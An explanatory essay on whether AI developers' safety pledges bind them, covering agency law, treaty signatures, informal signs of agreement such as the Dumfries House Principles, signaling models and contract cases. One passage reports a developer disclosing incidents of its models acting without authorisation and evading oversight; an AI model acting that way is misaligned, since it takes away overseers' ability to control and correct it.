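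According to *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026), the English Court of Appeal has confirmed that an outsider needs to inquire into a representative's authority only if the outsider has reason to believe it is lacking. A surprising promise can itself be a reason. In *Stavrinides*, a bank customer relied on a letter in which a relationship manager agreed to write off £3 million of debt in return for money that the bank was due to receive anyway. The judge found that the letter was forged, and that it was so extraordinary that it put the customer on notice. Two managers had signed the bank's earlier offers, but this letter had only the more junior manager's signature. A convenor can make the same comparison. If the chief executive signed a developer's previous pledges, a more demanding pledge signed only by the policy head should prompt a call to the company.

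The Privy Council took a similarly strict view in *East Asia Company Ltd v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo* (2019). A director had agreed to a share sale in "heads of agreement", a short document recording the main terms of a deal. The judges held that he had no apparent authority to do so, partly because the other side had not relied on any representation by the company, as Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2019) reported. Campbell adds in *Apparent authority* that the judges restated that reliance must be reasonable, although they did not need the point to decide the case. An honest belief in the signatory's authority would therefore not be enough for a convenor who ignored an obvious warning.

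The place of signing can also matter. In *Lee*, the judges treated actual authority as governed by the law of the state where the company was incorporated, and apparent authority as governed by the law of the place where the outsider relied on it. Under that approach, if a Delaware company's representative signed in Paris, Delaware law would determine whether the company had actually authorized the signature, and French law might determine whether the French hosts could reasonably assume that it had.

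### Approval afterwards and failure to object

A company can ratify an unauthorised promise, which normally has the same effect as authorising it in advance. The people who ratify it must have the power to make the promise themselves and must know its main terms. They can ratify it by a formal vote or by conduct that makes sense only if the company accepts the promise, such as taking its benefits.

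A company may approve something different from what its representative promised. In the Second Circuit's *Gumpert v. the Bon Ami Company* (1958), an executive relied on a committee resolution as evidence that someone already had authority to hire him. The judges thought the resolution could at most ratify the hiring on the terms it stated. So if a representative makes a 90-day pledge and the board responds by resolving to "support pre-release testing," the board has not clearly adopted the 90 days.

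Estoppel may also prevent a company from denying that someone acted for it, even if the company merely allowed that belief to spread. The American Law Institute applies estoppel where an outsider believed that the company was behind a transaction and justifiably changed position because of that belief, to its own detriment. The company must have caused the belief, deliberately or carelessly, or have known of it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose a government publishes a list of developers that have agreed to delay their models, and one of them knows that the junior employee who signed for it had no authority to do so. If that developer says nothing while a rival on the list holds back a finished product, the rival has a plausible case.

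A member of the public who was only reassured by the list has a much weaker case than someone who acted on it. Estoppel requires a person to have changed their position to their detriment, and English law also requires reliance for apparent authority. These doctrines developed to protect people who trade with a company, so they fit a safety pledge best when another developer, a customer or an investor has acted on it.

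### What each role can normally commit

The table gives starting points based on the general rules above and on how companies usually divide up work. They apply if the company has not widened or narrowed the role in writing, and a company's bylaws could change any row.

| Role | Can normally commit the company to | Normally needs further approval for |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Tests, published reports, hiring an auditor, the release date of one model | A standing promise to delay every flagship, or duties for the board itself |
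| President | Business that the company has placed under that office | Anything reserved to the chief executive or the board |
| Finance chief | Payments and borrowing within set limits, an audit budget | Release dates and limits on what models may do |
| General counsel | Routine legal undertakings | The underlying business decision |
| Policy head | Attendance, comments on drafts, provisional wording | Any promise that changes how the company trains or releases models |
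| Researcher | Usually nothing beyond assigned work | Any promise in the company's name |

The president's row is the hardest to fill in. Older American judgments give presidents wide powers, but often because the president ran the company. In 1928, the New York Court of Appeals allowed outsiders to presume that such a president had authority to make ordinary contracts, but let the company prove that he lacked it. The Second Circuit noted in *Schwartz v. United Merchants & Manufacturers* (1934) that the presumption did not extend to every contract the directors could authorise. When a developer has both a president and a chief executive, outsiders can infer less from the president's title and more from the company's past conduct, such as whether it has sent the president to sign comparable documents before.

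Chief executives can sometimes bind more than the company that employs them. Maitland Chambers' *Racing UK Ltd v Doncaster Racecourse Ltd* (2004) summarises a dispute over an agreement signed by a racecourse company's chief executive. He had no implied actual authority to make it, and Doncaster council did not ratify it. The agreement still bound the council, because the council's conduct had represented that he could contract on its behalf. By the same reasoning, a commitment signed by an AI developer's chief executive might also bind the developer's parent company, if the parent has presented the chief executive as speaking for it too.

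Finance chiefs have power over money. *Agency*, a case note in the *Michigan Law Review*, concerns Welch, who was his company's treasurer, general manager and executive vice-president. He borrowed $25,000 from a salesman in the company's name and kept the money. The company had to repay the loan because Welch had acted with apparent authority. The case is weaker evidence for someone who is only a finance chief, because Welch held several offices, and a power to borrow is little evidence of a power to delay a model.

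A general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, can be more useful for confirming that a pledge is authorised than for signing it. Companies often ask the same person to serve as secretary and keep the record of board decisions, so the general counsel is well placed to confirm that the board has approved the pledge. English law also gives a company secretary some authority to bind the company. In *Panorama Developments v Fidelis Furnishing Fabrics* (1971), a company secretary hired luxury cars, pretending they were for business, and used them himself. The company had to pay because arranging such things was part of his job.

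Policy heads and researchers may know the most about a pledge and still lack the power to make it. A policy head who is asked to negotiate can normally settle a draft, but her superiors decide whether to make the pledge. A researcher's expertise in a model's dangers does not give them legal authority to commit the company.

The American Law Institute notes that a person's apparent authority does not end just because their actual authority has. A policy head might still bind the company the day after she resigned if it had presented her as its negotiator and the convenor had no reason to know that she had left.

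### How states handle the same problem

Diplomats also negotiate promises that their superiors may have to approve. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines the effect of each step in that process. It applies to treaties between states, not to company pledges, but convenors can borrow its distinctions.

A negotiator can prove authority with "full powers", a document in which the competent authority of a state names the person who may represent it. Under Article 7, a representative can also act without the document if the practice of the states concerned, or other circumstances, show that those states meant to do without it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need to produce full powers. Ambassadors do not need them to adopt the text of a treaty with the country where they serve, but ordinarily need them to bind their state to it.

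A chief executive's office is not enough to commit a company to an extraordinary promise. This differs from the position of a foreign minister, whose office is enough for every act of concluding a treaty, however important the treaty is.

The convention also distinguishes agreeing on a text from agreeing to be bound by it. Under article 10, initialling or signing a text can fix it as final. Under article 12, a signature binds the state if the negotiating states meant it to, and initials count as a signature only if those states agreed that they would. A representative can also sign *ad referendum*, or subject to confirmation by their government, and the signature becomes a full one once the government confirms it. Article 14 covers treaties that need ratification, a further act by which the state consents to be bound.

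"Ratification" therefore has different meanings in the two fields. A state usually ratifies a treaty after a signature it had authorised, whereas a company's ratification validates an act it had not authorised. The closer counterpart to company ratification in treaty law is article 8, under which an unauthorised representative's act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

Most joint AI pledges leave these steps undefined. If a policy head initials a draft, the convenor may think the company has agreed, while the company thinks she has only confirmed the wording.

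### One pledge, five ways of agreeing to it

Suppose an AI developer called Larch is about to finish a flagship model. At a summit, a charity asks several developers to promise that, for their next flagship only, they will wait 90 days between giving it to outside testers and releasing it. Larch's head of policy, Maya, puts her initials beside Larch's name. A rival, Alder, then postpones its own launch.

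If Maya holds a written delegation from the board to "commit Larch to the 90-day pledge", she has express actual authority, and Larch has made the promise unless her initials mean only that she has checked the text. The wording of the delegation matters. If it allows her only to "agree the text of safety pledges", she has settled the wording of the pledge, but Larch has not yet promised anything.

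In another version of the case, there is no delegation. Larch's chief executive introduces Maya to the summit as "fully empowered to sign for us", although he has privately told her to refer any promise of a delay to the board. She has no actual authority, but Alder didn't know about the instruction and can trace its belief in her authority to the chief executive. Larch is probably bound if the chief executive could have promised the delay himself. If a 90-day delay is so important that only the board could promise it, his introduction may not help Alder, because he cannot give Maya a power he lacks. Alder's case would be stronger if he had told the summit that the board had approved the pledge, and if outsiders normally learned of Larch's board decisions from him.

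Maya could instead write "subject to board approval" next to her initials. Larch would not yet be committed, and Alder couldn't rely on her appearing to have authority, because the note shows that the board has yet to decide. This is close to a diplomat's signature *ad referendum*. If the board approves, Larch is committed to what the board approved. If the board never discusses the pledge, Larch remains uncommitted, and Alder bears the risk of having waited.

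In another version, Maya has no authority and nobody at Larch has suggested that she does. A week later, Larch's website advertises that the company "has joined the 90-day pledge", and its sales staff use the claim to win customers. If the chief executive or the board had the power to make the pledge and approved the campaign knowing the pledge's terms, Larch has probably ratified the pledge. A marketing team acting alone could not ratify a pledge it had no power to make. But if senior managers saw the page and left it up, Larch would find it hard to deny that it had accepted the pledge. If Alder held back its model because of the advertisement, it could also argue estoppel, but only for the delay after the advertisement appeared.

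Finally, Maya may sign "in a personal capacity". Larch has then promised nothing, even if she had delegated authority to commit the company, because she chose not to use it. Larch also cannot ratify her signature in the usual sense, since she didn't claim to act for the company, but it can make a new promise in the same terms. Maya cannot delay the model on her own, so her signature can be little more than a promise to argue for the delay inside Larch. If the charity prints Larch's logo beside her name, Larch would be wise to ask for a correction before Alder relies on the logo.

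## Reading informal signs of agreement

Companies often show agreement without signing anything. They send an executive to a launch, supply a friendly quotation or reply to a rival's post, and journalists then report that the industry has agreed. To judge how much such a sign means, an outsider has to separate what the company did from what other people concluded, then check what the company did next.

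### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles held two meetings on these principles, at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September 2026 and at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The guests from the four AI companies that appear in most reports were as follows.

| Company | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chair | Demis Hassabis, chair |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | Representatives, but not Huang |
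| OpenAI | Sarah Friar, chief financial officer | George Osborne, head of OpenAI for Countries |
| Anthropic | Tino Cuellar, head of global affairs | Liam Booth-Smith, regional policy leader |

ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) names all the September guests except Cuellar. The National identifies both Anthropic representatives, and Freedom Bunker reports that Huang was absent in December. Microsoft and Amazon also sent people to the palace.

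Few of these guests could have made major commitments on behalf of their companies. A finance chief or a policy head normally needs further approval before promising limits on what a company trains or releases. Hassabis was the best-known supporter in the industry, but he had stepped down in August from running Google's AI work, according to The National. Of the guests in the table, Huang was the only chief executive to attend either meeting, and he missed the launch.

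Three of the four companies sent someone less senior in December. They may have lost interest, but there are more ordinary explanations. Huang had appeared before a US Senate committee the day before the reception, as LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* noted, and the White House had met the six signatories to its own accord on the same day. Anthropic may have sent the person responsible for the region.

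Press reports described the companies' role in firmer terms than the convenor, the Ditchley Foundation, which wrote only that participants from the companies had "contributed to the development of the Principles". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), similarly described guidelines "developed with" the companies. But LBC reported that leading firms, including Nvidia, "have agreed" on the principles, and the BBC reported in its headline that tech giants had agreed to ten rules. LaCasse cited the BBC and referred to "the signing of the new principles", but called their binding nature unclear.

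These reports are not independent. LaCasse and Freedom Bunker both rely on the BBC for the claim that the companies agreed, and Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which describes the companies as having "put their names to" the text, lists the BBC among its sources. Several articles that report the agreement with confidence may therefore all depend on the BBC's choice of verb.

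Freedom Bunker also reports the reasoning behind the claim, which royal sources gave to PA, the British news agency. They said the companies' part in the drafting and attendance at the reception showed voluntary support. "Support" is weaker than "agreed", and it came from the host's side, which had an interest in the event looking successful.

The guest list is a good reason to doubt that attendance shows agreement. According to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*, the guests included the Vatican's ambassador to Britain, the head of the investment firm Blackstone and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. Nobody took the ambassador's presence to mean that the Vatican had committed to making AI transparent by design. Helping to draft the text is better evidence of agreement, but the talks were confidential. The King mentioned "robust debate,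 and on occasion, disagreement", but outsiders cannot tell which company objected to which line.

Freedom Bunker, a second-hand outlet, is a weak source for the claim that no company formally signed. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement makes the claim more believable because it names no signatories. If the charity had obtained signatures from OpenAI, Nvidia and Google DeepMind, it would have had strong reason to mention them.

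The companies' own words were cautious. Osborne's "we welcome" is the only quotation from an AI developer in the announcement. In The Straits Times's version of his remarks, Hassabis praised the principles at more length but in the first person singular, telling guests what "I really value about this initiative". He also liked that it "looks beyond regulation", which is unusual praise from someone who has just accepted a set of rules.

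Some of the principles, such as that prudence at the frontier is common sense, are so general that people who disagree can all accept them. Hassabis, who wants "time and space to get the science right", can accept that one, and so can Huang, who opposes a coordinated slowdown but told the September meeting that companies should hold back unsafe products. Other principles might require a company to change its products or refuse some customers. One is that decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care or liberty must remain human decisions. Another, reported by Thesis9 citing Politico, is that people should be able to appeal to a human over the most consequential uses of AI in health, justice, education and security. It matters much more whether a company accepted these principles, and a reception can't establish that. A developer would show that it accepted the right of appeal by writing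 it into its contracts with hospitals.

### The staff letter of July 2026

More than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies signed the July call for a way to slow frontier development, but their signatures do not by themselves show that their employers agreed.

An employer's name beside a signature normally just identifies the signer, as a professor's university does on an open letter. Unless the letter or the company indicates otherwise, it is safest to assume that all the signatories, including executives, signed in a personal capacity. This is true however many employees sign, because people without authority to commit a company don't gain it by signing together.

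If a company later endorses a staff letter in its own name, that separate act is much better evidence of the company's view than the letter itself. But it commits the company to nothing beyond what is in the letter. The July letter asked for an international framework, and creating one would mostly be up to governments, so a company could endorse the letter and keep training at full speed during the negotiations without breaking a promise.

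The letter is more useful as evidence about conditions inside the companies. A developer whose staff want a way to slow down will find it harder to drop a safety promise quietly, because employees can object, talk to journalists or leave. Events in September gave this some support. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a grave warning about the technology, and ABC News describes Amodei's essay on slowing down as a response. One resignation may have had more effect than a thousand signatures, perhaps because resigning means giving up a job.

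### The replies to Amodei in September 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued that the industry should pace its development and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Altman then made a matching promise and Musk said "Dario is right", which made it easy to infer that three rival companies had agreed to slow down.

A reply to Amodei could accept his opinion about the industry without matching his promise about evaluators. Musk agreed with the opinion but promised nothing. Altman's promise covered only evaluators, and a company can admit evaluators and still train its next model as fast as it likes.

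One way to tell a promise to act from agreement with a view is to ask whether the speaker would break their word by doing nothing. Altman would break his if OpenAI continued to have no outside evaluators. Musk only agreed with a view, because Amodei could be right even if xAI changed nothing. Had Musk written "Dario is right, and xAI will do the same", his post would have been a promise too, subject to the usual doubt about which of his companies he was speaking for.

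Strong language doesn't necessarily commit a company to anything. Days after the September meeting at Dumfries House, Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that if laboratories can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". That sounds more drastic than anything Amodei had proposed, but Huang didn't say who would decide that a laboratory had failed or promise that Nvidia would stop selling it chips.

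The companies' next actions also fit the narrow reading. On 29 September Musk and Huang both signed the White House Accord, whose quoted passages contain no duty to slow down. They signed the same text even though Musk had endorsed Amodei's argument and Huang had opposed a coordinated pause, so their earlier remarks would have been a poor guide to what either would sign.

### The Bletchley testing agreement

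Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, closed the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park by announcing that technology firms had agreed to let governments vet their models before release. The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* called the agreement non-binding. It also described a statement in which governments and companies accepted that both should help ensure external safety testing of frontier models.

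Sunak's announcement went further than the statement. A company can accept that governments should have a role in testing without promising to hand over a particular model before its launch. The promise most people remember came from Sunak, who had convened the summit and needed it to produce a result.

A dispute later arose over whether the laboratories had broken the agreement. Settling it would require knowing which models the agreement covered, how long before release testers should receive them, and whether testers could examine a model's inner workings or only send it questions. Nobody appears to have published terms that cover these points. If a developer gave British testers a week with an almost finished model and then released a slightly different version, Sunak and the developer could reasonably disagree about whether that broke the agreement.

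Attendance was as poor a guide to agreement at Bletchley as at the palace. Sunak was "delighted" that Musk had come. But as Sunak began his closing remarks, Musk posted a cartoon in which the delegates call AI a potential catastrophe and say they cannot wait to develop it first.

### How much a sign should change an outsider's mind

A sign of agreement is informative only if companies that will comply are more likely to give it than companies that won't. If every company would send someone to a royal reception whatever its plans, attendance is no evidence of whether a company will comply.

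Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect by showing how far new evidence should shift a probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of 100 developers will keep a safety pledge and 70 will not. An outsider who knows nothing else should put the chance that any one of them will comply at 30 per cent. A convenor invites them all to a launch, and 90 per cent of the developers that will comply send their head of policy, as do 70 per cent of those that won't. Of the 76 developers represented at the launch, 27 will comply and 49 will not, so the chance that any one of these will comply is 27 out of 76, or about 36 per cent.

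The convenor then asks for a signature that the board has approved. Suppose 60 per cent of the compliers provide one, but only 10 per cent of the others do. Then 18 compliers and 7 others sign, so a developer that signs has a 72 per cent chance of complying.

| Sign | Sent by the 30 that will comply | Sent by the 70 that won't | Chance that a sender complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of policy attends | 27 | 49 | 36% |
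| Board-approved signature | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| The same signature, once signing is routine | 18 | 35 | 34% |

In the last row, half of the developers that won't comply start to sign as well. The signature is then slightly less informative than attendance, even though the document and the ceremony are the same. This is a reason for caution about any accord that every invited company signs. The signatures may still show that all the companies have become more willing to comply, but they can't help an outsider tell which companies are more likely to do so.

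Absence can be stronger evidence than attendance. In the example, 3 compliers and 21 others send nobody, so an absent developer has a 12.5 per cent chance of complying. Absence therefore lowers the estimate by more than 17 points, compared with the 6 points that attendance added. The inference works only if the convenor invited the company and the company had no other reason to stay away, so Huang's absence in December is weak evidence.

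A second sign of agreement adds less evidence when it tends to accompany the first. Suppose the policy head attends and the press office also sends a friendly quotation, which is again 90 per cent likely from a complier and 70 per cent likely from anyone else. If the two signs were independent, they would raise the estimate to about 41 per cent. But a company that sends a guest usually sends a quotation as well, so the quotation adds almost nothing and the estimate should stay near 36 per cent. Repeated press reports raise the same problem when they all rely on one source.

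Nobody knows the true percentages for AI developers, so the method cannot produce a reliable figure for a real pledge. It is useful mainly because it makes outsiders ask how often a company that did not intend to comply would do the same thing, a question that people impressed by a launch tend to overlook.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing and nobody can check or enforce it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model, in which one side knows something, the other has to act on it, and the two want somewhat different things. In this model, cheap talk can carry information, but the message gets vaguer as the two sides' interests diverge.

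A version of their main example shows why. Suppose a developer's willingness to follow a pledge is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The developer wants outsiders to believe a number 10 points above the truth, and it is worse off the further their belief is from that target. If outsiders believed exact claims, a developer at 50 would claim 60. Outsiders would learn to subtract 10, developers would add more to compensate, and exact claims would become useless.

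Two vague messages can still be credible, however. Developers below 30 call themselves "cautious about the pledge" and developers above 30 call themselves "supportive". Outsiders guess the middle of each range, which is 15 for "cautious" and 65 for "supportive". A developer at 50 wants outsiders to guess 60, which is closer to 65 than to 15, so it says "supportive". A developer at 20 wants them to guess 30, which is closer to 15, so it says "cautious". A developer at exactly 30 has no preference, because it wants them to guess 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65.

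With these assumptions, if developers want to look 25 or more points better than they are, even the two vague messages carry no information. The same is true if every developer wants as much trust as it can get, which may be close to the position of a company about to sell shares or facing new legislation. A company has more reason to be honest when too much trust would hurt it, for example if a government would rely on its promised testing staff and then blame the company when they did not arrive.

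The model covers a single conversation, but developers deal with the same ministers, customers and staff for years, so a false statement can hurt them later. A chief executive's post therefore usually carries some risk, and the more specific it is, the easier it is to hold the speaker to it. Saying "we welcome" carries little risk, partly because later events are unlikely to prove it false.

### Costly signals

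Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act that takes effort can reveal what words can't. In his example, employers cannot see which applicants are productive. Productive workers are worth 2 units to an employer and the rest are worth 1, but education takes the less productive workers twice as much effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain qualification and 1 to everyone else, and the effort of getting it is equivalent to 0.75 units of pay for productive workers and 1.5 for the others. The extra unit of pay is worth the effort only to the productive workers, so the qualification identifies them correctly, even if they learned nothing useful while studying.

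The qualification separates the two groups only because it costs them different amounts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to an AI developer, and that it can earn one by letting inspectors read its internal test results. This costs a careful developer $20 million in staff time. A careless developer would spend the same amount and lose another $60 million when customers learned what the inspectors had found. Only the careful developer opens its records, because it gains $30 million by doing so and the careless one would lose $30 million. If the inspectors saw only a prepared presentation, the cost would be $20 million for both developers, and both would invite them in.

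A trip to Buckingham Palace is weak evidence that a company will keep its promise, because the trip costs a careless company no more than a careful one and the publicity is probably worth more than the travel costs. A signature approved by the board can be better evidence. Directors may ask management whether the company can keep the promise, and the minutes record the answer. Executives who plan to break it have to mislead the board or persuade it to join them, while those who plan to keep it only have to answer questions. This difference disappears if the text commits the company to nothing definite, because the directors then have nothing to ask about.

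A company can also send a costly signal by disclosing its own failures. The day before the September meeting at Dumfries House, OpenAI reported six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, including acting without authorisation and evading oversight, according to ABC News. A company with worse incidents to report would lose more from a truthful report, so the report has some value as a signal. It has less value if outsiders suspect the company chose which incidents to publish, or that the news would have come out anyway.

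### Grading the words

The five verbs below often appear in reports about safety pledges. The table grades how much each verb shows about a company when the company itself uses it, from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). In the examples, the fictional developer Larch replies to the 90-day testing pledge.

| Verb | Example | What Larch has conveyed | Would doing nothing break its word? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
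| Welcome | "Larch welcomes the pledge" | It is glad that the pledge exists | No | 1 |
| Support | "Larch supports the pledge" | It favours the aim and may help others pursue it | Rarely | 2 |
| Endorse | "Larch endorses the pledge" | It approves of the text and lets others use its name | Rarely, but it could not easily oppose the text later | 3 |
| Agree | "Larch agrees with the pledge" | It shares the view behind the text | No | 2 |
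| Agree | "Larch agrees to the pledge" | It accepts the terms | Yes, if the terms are definite | 4 |
| Commit | "Larch commits to waiting 90 days" | It has taken on a duty to act | Yes | 5 |

"Welcome" is the weakest sign of agreement because people with no commitments to carry out use it freely. The King welcomed the Dumfries House Principles, as did the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, who called them "a welcome contribution". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also welcomed them and, according to Thesis9, then argued that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. Osborne used the same word on behalf of OpenAI, so it is no stronger a sign of agreement from the company than from them.

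"Agree" is the hardest word to interpret because headlines usually leave out the preposition. "Tech giants agree principles" could mean that the companies share the values or that they accept the rules. Grades 2 and 4 are far apart, and an outsider can often tell which applies only by finding the company's own wording. The grades for "support" and "endorse" are closer, and people use the two words almost interchangeably in casual speech and writing.

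The rest of the sentence can raise or lower any of these grades. A company that is "committed to safety" has promised less than one that "agrees to give the testers our next model by 1 March". A verb chosen by a minister, a palace official or a reporter is evidence of what that person understood, so it should count for less than a weaker verb in the company's own statement. The best evidence of OpenAI's position on the Dumfries House Principles is therefore still "welcome", regardless of how many outlets wrote "agreed".

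### When informal agreement still helps

A weak sign of agreement can still be useful if it changes what companies expect of one another. Thesis9 makes a related case for the Dumfries House Principles. No body checks whether companies follow them, but campaigners, journalists and regulators have a public text to quote. If a company that welcomed the principles later builds a system that leaves people no way to reach a human, they can more easily show the gap between the company's words and its conduct.

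Informal agreement can also help rivals that would each prefer to be careful as long as the others are. Suppose Larch and its rival Alder must each decide whether to wait for safety tests or race ahead. Each gets 5 invented points if both wait and 2 if both race. If only one waits, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Larch can then expect to do better by waiting only if it thinks the chance that Alder will wait is above two-thirds.

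Suppose Larch starts from the 30 per cent estimate used earlier. Seeing Alder's policy head at a reception raises it to 36 per cent, which is not enough to stop Larch from racing. A board-approved signature from Alder would raise it to 72 per cent, and Larch would wait. An informal sign could change Larch's decision only if Larch already trusted Alder almost enough to wait. If the estimate started at 64 per cent, for example, seeing the policy head at the reception would raise it to nearly 70 per cent, and Larch would wait.

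If racing alone is worth 6 points instead of 4, Larch does better by racing however sure it is that Alder will wait, so more confidence in Alder won't change its choice.

Of the four episodes, the September exchange is the best evidence that informal statements can lead a rival to act. Amodei made a specific promise in public, and Altman then made the same one for OpenAI, as one would expect if each company was willing to act as long as it did not act alone. But that promise leaves a developer free to keep its pace. A company had the most to lose by slowing down alone, and on that step those who replied agreed with Amodei's view but did not make a promise.

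The Bletchley announcement may not have created a shared expectation, since the later dispute suggests that developers and the government understood "testing before release" differently. The announcement did help critics, because it gave them a public agreement that they could accuse a laboratory of breaking. It also helped those who wanted to put off legislation. Sunak accepted that binding requirements would probably be necessary in the end, but he argued that legislating takes time and added, "So far we’ve got the co-operation we need". An informal agreement can therefore delay the rules that would have made it enforceable, and if companies co-operate less than Sunak believed, the public has lost time in getting those rules.

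An informal text seems to help more when its readers would recognise a breach. They would recognise a breach of the right to appeal to a human fairly easily. If an insurer uses AI to refuse a treatment, the patient can find out whether a person will hear the appeal, and can point to the principle if nobody will. Readers would not recognise a breach of "prudence at the frontier", because a developer can call itself prudent whether it releases a model after one week of testing or waits six months.

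## Testing whether the companies have made a contract

A developer can agree to a safety pledge in plain words, through someone with full authority, without making a contract. A contract lets the other side ask a court for money or an order, so judges require more than a sincere promise. They look for an offer that someone accepted, something given in exchange, terms definite enough to apply, and an intention to be legally bound.

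### What a court looks for

An offer is a proposal that the other side can turn into a deal by saying yes. Suppose the fictional developer Larch writes to its rival Alder, "We will give outside testers 90 days with our next flagship if you do the same", and Alder replies "Agreed". Larch has made an offer and Alder has accepted it. If Larch only announces on its website that it tests every flagship for 90 days, it has described its own policy, and Alder has nothing to accept.

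Lawyers call what is given in exchange for a promise "consideration". Another promise is enough, so Alder's promise of 90 days can be consideration for Larch's. If Larch promises a charity that it will test its models and the charity promises nothing back, there is normally no contract in either the United States or England. English law also requires the consideration to come from the person who sues, a rule that counted against the tyre maker in the House of Lords case *Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre Company, Limited and Selfridge and Company, Limited* (1915). But English law will enforce a one-sided promise made in a deed, a formal document that states it is a deed, so a developer could bind itself to a charity this way.

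The terms have to be definite enough for a judge to tell whether the company has kept them. A period of "90 days" is definite enough, but "adequate testing" may not be. Judges can fill small gaps by looking at the usual practice of a trade, as they do with bank loans, but AI developers have little settled practice.

English law treats the intention to be legally bound as a separate requirement. Judges normally presume it in commercial agreements, as e-lawresources' *Rose & Frank Co v Crompton Bros* explains. American law does not generally require the parties to prove this intention, though a clear statement that they want no legal consequences will usually prevent a contract. The difference is smaller in practice, because American judges also consider intention when companies announce a deal before finishing the documents. Judges in both countries look at what the parties said and did rather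 than what they privately thought.

### Agreements in principle

Companies often announce that they have agreed "in principle" while lawyers are still drafting. In *Teachers Ins. and Annuity Ass'n v. Tribune Co*, a federal judgment from New York, Leval (1987) described two ways such an early agreement can bind.

In a complete deal awaiting paperwork, the parties have settled everything they thought they needed to settle and have agreed to be bound. The formal document would only record the deal, so either party can demand performance even if nobody signs it. In what Leval called a binding preliminary commitment, the parties have settled the main terms and promised to negotiate the rest in good faith. They may honestly fail to agree on the rest, so neither can demand the final deal, but they can't walk away or insist on conditions that contradict the settled terms.

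The case concerned a $76 million loan. Tribune, which owned the New York *Daily News*, wanted a firm commitment from a lender, and five lenders had turned it down. Teachers, which provides pensions and insurance to educational institutions, sent a letter offering the loan for 14 years at 15.25 per cent. Under its terms, Tribune's acceptance would create "a binding agreement". Tribune's outside lawyer advised against signing those words, but its treasurer signed anyway and added that the board still had to approve.

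Interest rates then fell sharply, and Tribune refused to continue unless Teachers agreed that the loan would go ahead only if Tribune could keep it off its balance sheet. Leval held that both sides had to keep negotiating on the agreed terms, and that Tribune was not free to abandon the loan just because it had reserved its board's approval. This qualifies the usual view that a signature "subject to board approval" commits nobody. If the rest of the document describes a binding agreement, the company may at least have to negotiate honestly and put the result to its board.

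Suppose Larch and Alder sign a letter labeled a binding agreement to test their next flagship models for 90 days, but leave the choice of testers open. On Leval's reasoning, Alder could not demand that testing start until the companies had chosen the testers, but it could object if Larch refused to test for more than ten days.

Leval also recognised a strong presumption that an agreement is not binding when it has open terms, needs further approvals and provides for a formal contract later. New York's state courts have since become warier of his federal categories. Ropes & Gray's *Important decision regarding enforceability of bank commitment papers* (2010) reports that the state's highest court rejected them. An appeal court then held that a detailed summary of loan terms from the bank CIBC was not a contract, because it depended on later documents and the parties had never explicitly agreed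 to be bound in the meantime. English judges are stricter, and generally refuse to enforce a bare agreement to negotiate.

### How Pennzoil won without a signed merger agreement

*Texaco v. Pennzoil*, Warren's (1987) opinion for the Texas Court of Appeals, concerned a much larger dispute. In early January 1984, the oil company Pennzoil agreed with two of Getty Oil's shareholders on a plan to take over the company. Gordon Getty controlled about 40.2 per cent of the shares as a trustee, and the J. Paul Getty Museum held about 11.8 per cent. All three signed a four-page memorandum, which needed the approval of Getty Oil's board.

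Getty Oil's board rejected Pennzoil's price of $110 a share as too low. On 3 January it voted 15 to 1 to accept Pennzoil's proposal if Pennzoil added a later payment of at least $5 a share, and there was evidence that Pennzoil agreed during a break in the meeting. The next day, both sides announced that they had "agreed in principle" to a merger, subject to a definitive agreement, but nobody signed one. Texaco offered the trust $125 a share, and on 6 January the board withdrew its counterproposal to Pennzoil and accepted Texaco's offer.

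Pennzoil sued Texaco for knowingly inducing the Getty side to break a contract. The jury found that the Getty side had intended to bind itself on 3 January. It put Pennzoil's loss at $7.53 billion and added $3 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish. The appeal judges upheld the finding of a contract after considering four factors from New York law:

1. Had anyone expressly reserved the right not to be bound until signing? The announcement made the "transaction" subject to a definitive agreement, but the jury could treat that as routine detail.
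2. Had one side begun to perform, and had the other accepted the performance? There was little sign of this, but Texaco had intervened within about 48 hours.
3. Had the parties agreed all the essential terms? The jury could reasonably regard the open points as details for the lawyers.
4. Would people normally expect a signed contract for so large a deal? They would, which favoured Texaco but did not decide the case.

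Texaco's witnesses said that "agreement in principle" means in business that there is no contract yet, while Pennzoil's said it means that only details remain. Lawyers on the Getty side testified that they had changed "agreement" to "agreement in principle" to show that nothing was binding. The jury did not have to accept this, since an intention that a party keeps to itself does not count. *Pennzoil v. Texaco* (1988), a law review article, points out that Getty gave Pennzoil no open sign of dissatisfaction, although it knew that Pennzoil felt bound.

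The appeal judges decided only that the jury's view was reasonable, and another jury might have found for Texaco. According to Texas Standard, Pennzoil's lawyer, Jamail, got a witness from the New York side to admit that a promise was less sacred when billions were at stake. An AI developer could face the same difficulty if it had to explain to a jury why nobody should have taken its safety promise seriously.

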